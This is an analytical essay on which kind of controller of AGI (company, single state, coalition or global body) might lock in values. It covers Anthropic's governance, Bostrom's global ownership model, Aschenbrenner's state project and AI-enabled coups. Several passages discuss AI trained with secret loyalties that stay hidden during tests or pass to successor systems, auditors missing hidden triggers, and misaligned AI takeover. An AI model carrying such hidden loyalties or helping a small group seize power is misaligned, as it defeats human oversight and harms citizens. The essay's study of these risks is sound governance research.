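Political scientists can't measure whether past rulers wanted to make their values permanent, but they can show how those rulers usually lost power. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders in Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups and popular uprisings removed 32. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that about half of the regime changes they studied replaced one autocracy with another.

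Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that whether a democracy survived between 1950 and 1990 depended heavily on its wealth. The poorest democracies had an expected lifespan of less than a decade, but no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975.

How long each kind of controller stays in power is weak evidence of which is more likely to lock in values. A democracy may last because its voters can change the ideas that govern it, and an autocracy that falls after 15 years may be followed by another with the same outlook.

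The figures are more useful for showing which checks AGI might remove. Two-thirds of the autocrats in Svolik's count fell to insiders, whom loyal AI could replace. The record of rich democracies may also be a poor guide to how they would fare with AGI. Wealth has protected them, perhaps partly because their governments have depended on citizens' work and taxes. AGI could make a country far richer than Argentina was in 1975 while leaving its citizens' labour with almost no economic value, a situation no democracy faced between 1950 and 1990.

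## Private companies as controllers, one or several

A company has no army and no voters. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a de facto world government, because the government of its home country starts with much more military and police power. That government can also monitor the company and take control of it, or threaten to, once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful.

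This check works only if the government notices in time, and officials might notice too late if they judge a company by its public products. They would also need to be willing to act against a company whose AI their army might already depend on.

Forethought expects that if a company came to rule the world, its internal checks would be poor protection. Nobody has designed corporate governance to restrain political power, or tested whether it can. By default, a company's AGI would obey either the chief executive, which would probably mean autocracy, or the company's formal governing bodies. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them all once AGI had made their cooperation unnecessary. Even if the formal rules held, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

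A company could therefore be a worse ruler than a democratic state and still be the smaller risk, if it is much less likely to end up ruling. But according to the note, the government is also expected to intervene if a private project reaches AGI first, and officials would then be setting up a government project in haste and without allies. If the case for private AGI is that the state can always seize it, that case also depends on who would control it afterwards.

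### How control works at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the votes like this:

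| Who votes | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share that their joint company holds | 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Holders of Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public | The other 49.9 percent of those votes |
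| Employees other than the founders, through Class E shares | Certain limited matters |

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and their share has no expiry date.

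The founders' share expires once their joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Four founders who agree should therefore be able to decide most shareholder votes. The company warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

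The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the vote. The arrangement lets them give up profit for safety without fearing a shareholder revolt, but it also prevents shareholders from removing them if their judgement fails.

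Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, even though the trust's majority on the board looks like the main check on the founders. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only after enough of them leave. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance in general than to AI safety.

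Similar arrangements have a poor record. According to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, described in Fortune (2026), only three for-profit companies have ever given a guardian of their mission the power to override investors. One attempt failed, another has broken down once, and the third is Anthropic's. Three cases can't establish a failure rate, but OpenAI's shows how a formal power can fail when somebody uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

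OpenAI's staff could reverse the decision because the company couldn't function without them. If AI systems did most of the research, that influence would pass to whoever could give the systems orders.

### Who could change Claude's goals

An alignment target is the written goals and rules that developers train an AI system to follow. Anthropic calls Claude's a constitution. A company's directors are ultimately responsible for its business, so the board should have the final say on the constitution, even if employees write it and the chief executive approves most changes. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust objected to a change, it could replace a majority of the directors, unless the founders and employees overruled it. Users and public shareholders have no formal power to stop a change, and the US government could do so only by passing a law or intervening directly.

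When Anthropic first set up the trust, its trustees could choose one of five directors, and this number was due to rise in stages to three. The trustees can act only on what they know. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, under that design, they also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly affect the company. This notice would protect Claude's goals only if a change to the constitution counted as one of those actions. It wouldn't stop an engineer from secretly training Claude to favour one person, since the engineer wouldn't ask the board first.

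Today, death or retirement would end the founders' control within a few decades, but if AI led to treatments for ageing, three founders could keep control for centuries. A fixed expiry date would avoid this problem, although the people in control might find a way to postpone it.

### One Western project or several

Anthropic has several competitors, which limits how much depends on its own rules. Some policy proposals would remove that competition by merging AGI development in the United States and allied countries into a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and expect such a project to work very closely with the US government.

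Racing each other tempts Western companies to neglect safety, and a merger would end that race. Anthropic's filing shows some of this pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the company says that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself, and that most measures to slow development have to apply to the whole industry. Hadshar and Davidson still think a merger could help only a little, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competition also has some good effects, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

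Merging the West's AI projects into one could help or hurt it in the race with China. Pooling all its computing power might lengthen its lead and give it time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. A single project might also be slower and less inventive than several. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it harder to order a pause, however long the lead.

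A merger's effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than several small ones combined. The government could instead provide or require strong security at every company. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal the most important system in the world.

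They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good systems to keep their customers, so other people get access to advanced AI. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. It would also have no rivals with the expertise to detect secret loyalties in its AI, meaning hidden instructions to serve one person or group. Rules could require the monopoly to share its technology and accept outside checks, but its leaders could drop these rules more easily than a competing company could stop serving its customers.

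Hadshar and Davidson tentatively prefer several projects, mainly for this reason. They stress their uncertainty and name assumptions that could reverse their view if wrong. One is that the risk of misaligned AI taking over is below 10 percent. A reader who puts that risk much higher and thinks regulation can't restrain competing companies has a good reason to prefer one project.

They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies that would adapt and sell them. With several projects, each could need a central body's approval to train any much more capable system. The leader could also be required to sell its competitors any model that took less than a tenth of the computing power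 of its best one, which would limit its lead.

Some people think this comparison is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit.

Having several companies reduces the chance that one chief executive chooses the values that last, but it does less to make those values varied. Companies that train their systems on similar text, sell to the same customers and obey the same regulator may choose nearly identical alignment targets. If all of them taught their AI to ignore the welfare of digital minds, for example, competition wouldn't correct the error unless customers cared about it.

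### Selling shares to the whole world

Another proposal keeps AGI in private hands but lets far more people own it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes one or more AGI companies whose shares people and governments everywhere can buy. Each company's home government would regulate it and could stop it from releasing unsafe products or developing more advanced models. But that government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. The company could spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder.

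In one version, anyone in the world could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. No country could own more than, say, 20 percent.

Bostrom sees several advantages in letting companies with outside investors control AGI. Property law is old and well tested, unlike any new institution for governing AGI. Rich and powerful investors would have a personal reason to defend it. Rival countries could buy a stake and some influence instead of racing or resorting to sabotage, though he doubts this would currently persuade them to give up their own projects. The arrangement could also start at once, since leading AI companies already have many outside investors.

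He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. It is about 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans have equal influence and nobody else has any.

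If the concern is control by a small group, the national project looks better than global share ownership. The richest 1 percent of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably an even larger proportion of its shares. In the national project, 4.2 percent of the world's people have equal influence, so any 1 percent of humanity has at most 24 percent of the influence. Global share ownership excludes fewer people, but it gives the richest 1 percent about twice as much power. The 24 percent figure assumes that the project stays under democratic control, which Bostrom considers optimistic.

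Shares with extra votes could concentrate power much further. Suppose a company issues a million shares, of which 990,000 have one vote, 9,000 have 10 votes and 1,000 have 1,000 votes. The last group is 0.1 percent of the shares but has 48 percent of the votes. Ownership could look very widely spread while a few dozen people ran the company. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely distributed too, but companies going public have been moving the other way. Lichtenberg reports that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

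Intermediaries hold many of the ordinary votes. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares them to elected politicians, who also make decisions for many people. The comparison is weak, since people usually choose a fund for its returns and fees and may not know how it votes.

Even a company with one vote per share would answer only to its owners. They could question its managers and replace its directors, which is accountability in Bovens's sense, but most of the people affected by the company could do neither. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares on behalf of the poor, though this would happen only if they had the money and chose to. Shareholders also want profit, although Bostrom expects them to care about many other things when a product could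 transform their own lives.

Shareholders may also be too slow to oversee a company during an intelligence explosion, because they usually vote once a year and decisions might be needed within days. Bostrom accepts that the faster events move, the more the outcome will depend on the values and abilities of the people in key posts. He suggests that officials could meet the company's leaders regularly, work inside the company or sit on a permanent oversight board.

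Bostrom's safeguards against seizure also weaken the check that, according to Forethought, makes a company the least likely world ruler. A government will hesitate longer before sending in the police if it has promised never to take over the company and its leading citizens own shares in it. It could still order the company to stop, but data centres abroad would make the order harder to enforce if the company refused. Bostrom mentions one possible remedy, a technical system that lets several parties acting together disable the hardware remotely. This would restrain the company much more than a shareholder vote, and it wouldn't require anyone to own shares.

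### The American dispute over public ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the American public a half stake in each of the country's largest AI companies. Companies above a revenue threshold would pay a one-off 50 percent tax, in shares, into a public fund. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and paying out 5 percent of it in the first year would give each person about $1,000. According to 杨's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, a Chinese-language report based on Bloomberg's coverage, the threshold would be $200 million in annual revenue and the government would get equal representation on each company's board.

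Public ownership had unusual support. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own shares, though less than 50 percent. President Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public", and his administration had already acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

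The three men were proposing different things. Sanders wanted a 50 percent stake to give the public decision-making power, which Altman didn't agree to. Trump talked mainly about sharing the benefits of AI's success. At Anthropic, Class N shares, which partners such as Amazon and Google hold, earn the same as Class A shares but generally have no votes. A government that owned every Class N share would receive a great deal of money but have almost no say in the company. If it instead owned half of the Class A shares, it would have about 25 percent of the vote on most matters, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. To affect Claude's goals, a public stake would have to come with board seats or a veto, as in Sanders's bill.

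Sanders argues that a few of the richest people on Earth, who want only to make as much money as possible, shouldn't control a technology as revolutionary as AI. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in major companies more generally and believe that critics overlook their civic benefits. Public directors would also see a company's plans, so the government would be less likely to discover too late how far the company's AI had advanced.

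Opponents of public stakes in AI companies object to the power these would give the government. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the state would gain major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. A government that depended on AI dividends might also be slow to pass safety laws that reduced them. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) argues that public stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mostly accuses Republicans of inconsistency, which is not evidence of whether the policy would work.

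The concern about concentrated power is the most relevant to lock-in. If one government had a veto at every leading company, the companies would no longer be independent in the way Hadshar and Davidson value. A veto can stop a chief executive from imposing personal values on an AI, but it can also stop the company from correcting values that the government likes. Much would depend on who appointed the commissioners and whether a president could dismiss them. If a president could, the commission would not really be independent, and the president would gain influence over every major alignment target.

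### The White House commitment

The US government took a much milder step on 29 September 2026, when Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that those controls work, and set up a board committee to review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and give oversight staff enough authority to act.

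The commitment is voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports differing reactions to the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would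 reduce the risks. The article adds that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

An outside auditor with enough access to the models and their training could make secret loyalties harder to hide. But the auditor would report to a committee of the company's board, and no outside body could punish the company for ignoring the findings. The audits would also cover only whether the company's controls work, not whether its AI has the right goals, so a company could pass every audit while openly training its AI to keep the founders' values forever.

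## A single state as controller

A government that controlled advanced AI would already command an army and a police force, so it could do more harm than a company that started with neither. But a democratic government faces elections, courts and constitutional rights, which might restrain it better than any board of directors could restrain a company. People who want one democracy to lead in AI rely on these institutions to keep its government in check. Their critics reply that AI could leave the institutions in place but powerless.

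### Why one democracy might lead

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will be able to dominate everyone else, so the winner should be a democracy. A dictator who won could use near-perfect AI lie detection to check every citizen for dissent, and could rule through robotic police that never rebel.

Aschenbrenner supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. Someone who worries about lock-in could accept that reasoning without thinking that the United States is especially virtuous.

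The chapter *IV. The Project* argues that a state should control superintelligence instead of a company. It predicts that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. A chief executive with such a weapon could overthrow the government without the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. American courts, laws and military traditions have restrained the government for more than two centuries, while the special rules that AI companies invented for themselves, according to the chapter, collapsed the first time they were tested.

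He also thinks only a government could protect the AI from Chinese spies and slow down when necessary. A project could spend six months making its systems safe if it had a two-year lead, but not if its lead were two months. Competing companies would find it hard to agree on such a pause.

He expects AI companies to work on the project for the Pentagon, roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so it need not be a government laboratory. The companies would sell civilian products once the dangerous period is over. He admits that this would give private companies an unusually large role in something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one. The contractors' engineers could still train the AI, so they would keep some control over it whatever the official chain of command.

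Aschenbrenner presents most of this as a prediction. He thinks the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anybody likes it, and that it would do the job better if it started early. If he is right, the rules the government adopts before it takes over matter more than whether a company would be a safer controller.

### What the winner would have to do

Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other rivals a deal. The rivals would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

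It is hard to see who would enforce that promise. Nuclear powers keep agreements partly because each can hurt the other, but a country with a decisive advantage would have nothing to fear from breaking its word. Foreigners couldn't vote the American government out either. The promise would depend on Americans continuing to care about it, perhaps for centuries. Even if they did, the rulers of an authoritarian country could still lock in values at home with whatever AI the deal allowed them.

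The case also assumes that American institutions would work as well after the victory as before it. Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals' ability to refuse illegal orders. Yet he also says that perfectly obedient robots would free a dictator from the risk of a coup, and American robots could be just as obedient. He points out that the US military could already seize power, but most of its more than a million members would have to take part or let it happen.

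His comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar weakness. A president can threaten a city with a nuclear bomb but can't use one to collect taxes, run a ministry or identify disloyal judges. AI could do all of these, so it would be far more useful for governing people against their will.

Aschenbrenner knows that anyone who held this power would be tempted to use it. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and notes that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. The checks and balances are the part of the plan that matters most for lock-in, but he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how they would operate.

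Later papers have begun to address the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) acknowledges that traditional checks and balances were never meant for such concentrated power. It recommends mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. However, an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so a copy of that system would stop a rogue engineer or general but not the president.

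### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence should be afraid to race. It grants that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

A race to build superintelligence makes war more likely. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have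 time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb the project.

The RAND researchers who criticised mutual assured AI malfunction doubted that either country could carry out such an attack without nuclear weapons. That makes this argument less certain, though a frightened government might still attempt one.

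A race also makes it more likely that people will lose control of the AI. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave the least time to find out whether the AI was safe, and an AI able to defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. Aschenbrenner proposes building a long lead and using part of it for safety work, but a long lead would also frighten China most. His plan requires a lead long enough for that work but not so alarming that it provokes an attack.

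The third argument is that if a few people controlled an AI that could defeat any foreign army, they could also use it to defeat their fellow citizens. The race would increase this danger, because the project would have to move fast and in secret, without public debate. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would.

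This last argument matters most for lock-in. It is strong against a project run by a handful of people, but weaker against one that divides control among people who don't trust each other. Katzke and Futerman suspect that no limits on superintelligence would work, but they don't show that dividing control must fail.

### When holding back makes sense

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to prevent the race would be too unstable, because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. Katzke and Futerman reply that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

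Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. The figure is low because a country that races alone still risks war, an uncontrollable AI and the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 8 points, q would have to be above 33 percent. If it were worth 12, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view. The two sides therefore disagree more about how good it would be to win than about whether treaties work.

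In a second example, from Katzke and Futerman, the risk of dictatorship at home changes a government's decision. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If these outcomes are equally bad, the United States should go ahead. But if there is also a 15 percent chance that a project which kept control of its AI would end in dictatorship at home, the total risk of going ahead rises to 23.5 percent (10 percent plus 15 percent of the remaining 90), and holding back becomes safer.

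But the people making this decision might see the risk differently. A president who expected to control the AI might regard more power at home as a benefit. A government could then choose to race even though its citizens, if they understood the risks, would prefer it to hold back.

### How a small group could capture a democracy

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. The head of a government or an army could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with AI systems that obey only that leader. This might happen gradually and for good reasons, since AI soldiers would save lives and AI officials would save money. Each replacement would remove someone who could refuse an order, but none would look like an attack on democracy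 on its own.

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If copies of one AI system with the same 80 percent chance of obeying replace all ten, the order succeeds 80 percent of the time. Real commanders influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller. Still, with copies of one system, there is only one decision to influence. Replacing commanders with AI could also make a democracy safer, if developers managed to build a system that almost never obeyed such orders.

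The danger could also come from those who build the AI. They might give it a secret loyalty to themselves that would stay hidden during tests and while the army was adopting the system. An elected president could be the victim of such a coup without ever having suspected the army's AI. If AI systems trained their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn about a few people having sole access to the best AI. This access could give them better political strategy, more persuasive messages, stronger cyberattacks and new weapons, while their opponents had only much weaker systems. Over months or years, they might use these advantages to gain power long before anyone could accuse them of attempting a coup.

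Unlike a company, a single state project combines these dangers, because the same person might command the army and direct the AI. Merging a country's AI companies into the project would also remove the rivals best able to detect a secret loyalty.

No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the argument rests on what AI might be able to do and on how past coups succeeded or failed. It is most convincing for a period when AI can replace most soldiers and officials, and much less so while leaders still depend on people. The transition could be the most dangerous time, since leaders might already have loyal AI in the most important positions while the laws governing those positions were still written for people.

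### What would remain of the difference from an autocracy

Before a capture, a democracy that led in AI would be much safer than an autocracy that did. The table shows what might happen to its advantages afterwards:

| | Autocracy | Democracy | Would the difference survive capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the leader | Party insiders or generals might do it | Voters, legislators or courts can do it | No, if loyal AI enforces the leader's orders |
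| Criticism | Censors suppress much of it | Journalists and opposition parties can publish it | Only until the leader controls the media |
| The AI's goals | The ruling party sets them | The government sets them, and others can challenge them | Yes, if the leader can't retrain the AI |
| Independent organisations | Few can resist the centre | Companies, courts and regional governments may resist | Partly, if they have good AI of their own |
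| Foreign partners | They may have little influence | Democratic allies may threaten to withdraw support | Partly, while the leader still needs them |

The differences most likely to survive are those that don't depend on the leader's cooperation. A free press wouldn't last long under a leader who could close newspapers without anyone's help. An AI that refused to close them might last, as long as nobody loyal to the leader could change its goals. Foreign chip suppliers could also make the leader's position difficult, but only until the country could make its own chips.

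A captured democracy could even be worse than an ordinary autocracy. If an autocratic party's leaders share power and can remove one another, they have to bargain among themselves. That restraint would be missing in a democracy where one person commands all the important AI systems. An autocracy could lose it too if one leader gained sole control of the AI.

A democracy therefore has two main advantages. Its institutions would stop mattering only if someone captured it, and they provide time and means to prevent that. The value of democratic leadership depends on how well a country uses that time. Even in a country with elections and courts, AI systems won't be loyal to the constitution unless someone deliberately builds them that way.

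### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most direct safeguard would be to give AI soldiers and officials the same duty to refuse that human ones have. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles ahead of its operators' instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse, and governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI.

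It is difficult to decide which orders are unlawful. Suppose a president declares an emergency, postpones an election and orders the army to occupy the legislature. The president's lawyers say an old statute permits this, and a court disagrees two days later. AI soldiers that obeyed until the court ruled would have completed the occupation. But soldiers that refused every order of doubtful legality might fail to defend the country against a real attack.

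Setting different rules for different orders could reduce the problem. The AI could respond to a foreign missile at once but wait for a court's approval before using force against legislators, judges or protesters. To get around this rule, a president would need to control the court or convince the AI that foreign agents were behind a protest.

Lawful orders can be dangerous as well. A governing party with a large enough majority could change the election laws and then order the AI to enforce them. An AI that merely obeyed the law would enforce them. If developers instead taught the AI to protect democracy even against the law, they would have to decide in advance what democracy requires, and some of their views might become very hard to change.

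Someone must also be able to correct the AI's mistakes, and whoever can retrain it can remove its willingness to refuse. That willingness protects little if the president can order the retraining. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any retraining would help, though they could still approve it if most of their members were captured.

### Sharing access and checking for hidden loyalties

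Another safeguard is to ensure that the people who oversee the government have AI as good as its own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several independent groups. If a state ran the project, the legislature could use AI to examine the budget for signs of a secret military programme, and courts could use it to test the government's claims about an emergency.

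This works only if the AI helps those who use it. If one project supplies AI to the army, the legislature and the courts, an AI with a hidden loyalty could mislead all three at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupt developer couldn't control them all. A country that had merged all its AI companies into one project would have no independent suppliers.

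Sharing also creates a risk of theft, because more people and computers would have access to the AI. The government could run the systems in secure data centres and let others use them remotely, but it could then cut off access during a crisis. It would have the strongest motive to do so when its critics most needed the AI. Equal access also wouldn't help if the same party controlled every branch and its members were unwilling to oppose their leader.

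Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties by examining the training data, questioning the AI and studying its internal workings. They would have to confirm that the army was using the same system they had examined, and repeat the check after every update. Even then, they might miss a loyalty that appeared only in response to a signal they didn't know. An auditor who found one would need to report it to someone who could shut down the system and was not part of the plot.

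Secrecy would make all of this harder in a state project than in a company. A government can classify the training data, restrict who may become an auditor and forbid auditors to speak in public. Some of this secrecy would be necessary to keep the AI from foreign spies. A project could give legislators from opposing parties and a few judges the same security clearance as its own leaders, but everyone else would have to trust this small group to speak up for them.

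### The bills before Congress

In December 2026, members of the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. None would create the project Aschenbrenner expected. Instead, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would leave development to companies and give a new regulator in the Commerce Department a system for evaluating models. The government would gain the power to block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how they would do this:

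| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
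| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

Each proposal would make it harder for a company to gain great power before the government noticed. The SAFE AI Act would do the most, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. A chief executive planning to seize power would probably keep the best model inside the company, so tests that applied only to released products could miss it. The regulator could also require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

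Many campaigners want the government to have this kind of authority. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

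The same powers could help a president who wanted to control AI. If a company's model refused to help officials identify the government's critics, the commerce secretary, who serves in the president's cabinet, might delay the model's approval or call it dangerous until the company changed the model to comply. A court could overrule the decision, but the company might lose months of sales while it waited and decide that giving in was cheaper. A president could also use the power to limit the growth of capabilities, applying it strictly to most companies and exempting a loyal one.

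The proposals offer some protection against this. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises due process and says the emergency power would target models that pose a serious and immediate danger. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a president couldn't use them to remove every other source of regulation. The independent testers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals could also contradict a secretary who exaggerated a danger, whereas government evaluators might fear for their jobs.

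The executive branch already has considerable influence over AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would largely formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A law with clear grounds for blocking a model and quick appeals could therefore restrain the president more than the current informal arrangement, while a vague law would add legal force to the pressure companies already feel.

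Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's power to halt models by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have the act's strongest power without most of the testing system that could show whether an order was justified.

Rules for companies may also fail to cover a government that builds its own AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, required annual independent audits of "large" developers, defined as those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A government department that trained its own AI would have no revenue, so the definition wouldn't cover it however much it spent. To protect against capture, a law would have to apply the same tests to the government's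 own systems and send the results to people the president couldn't dismiss.

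## A coalition of democracies or a global body as controller

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought suggests that several democracies should run the first AGI project together. If one of their governments turned authoritarian, the others could resist, since other governments are among the few bodies that a president can't dismiss. A body open to every state would give far more people a say, but Forethought considers it less feasible and perhaps less safe.

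### From AGI project to world government

The argument starts with the project's governing board, which would by default decide what its AGI and all later systems aim for. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could stop it. Forethought imagines it automating more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly building an army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and seizing resources in space. The project would then in effect be a world government, though nobody had founded it as one. Whether to give power back, for example by publishing its models, would be its own choice.

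This requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and largely confined to one project. Forethought thinks the evidence doesn't rule that out. It also lists a less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

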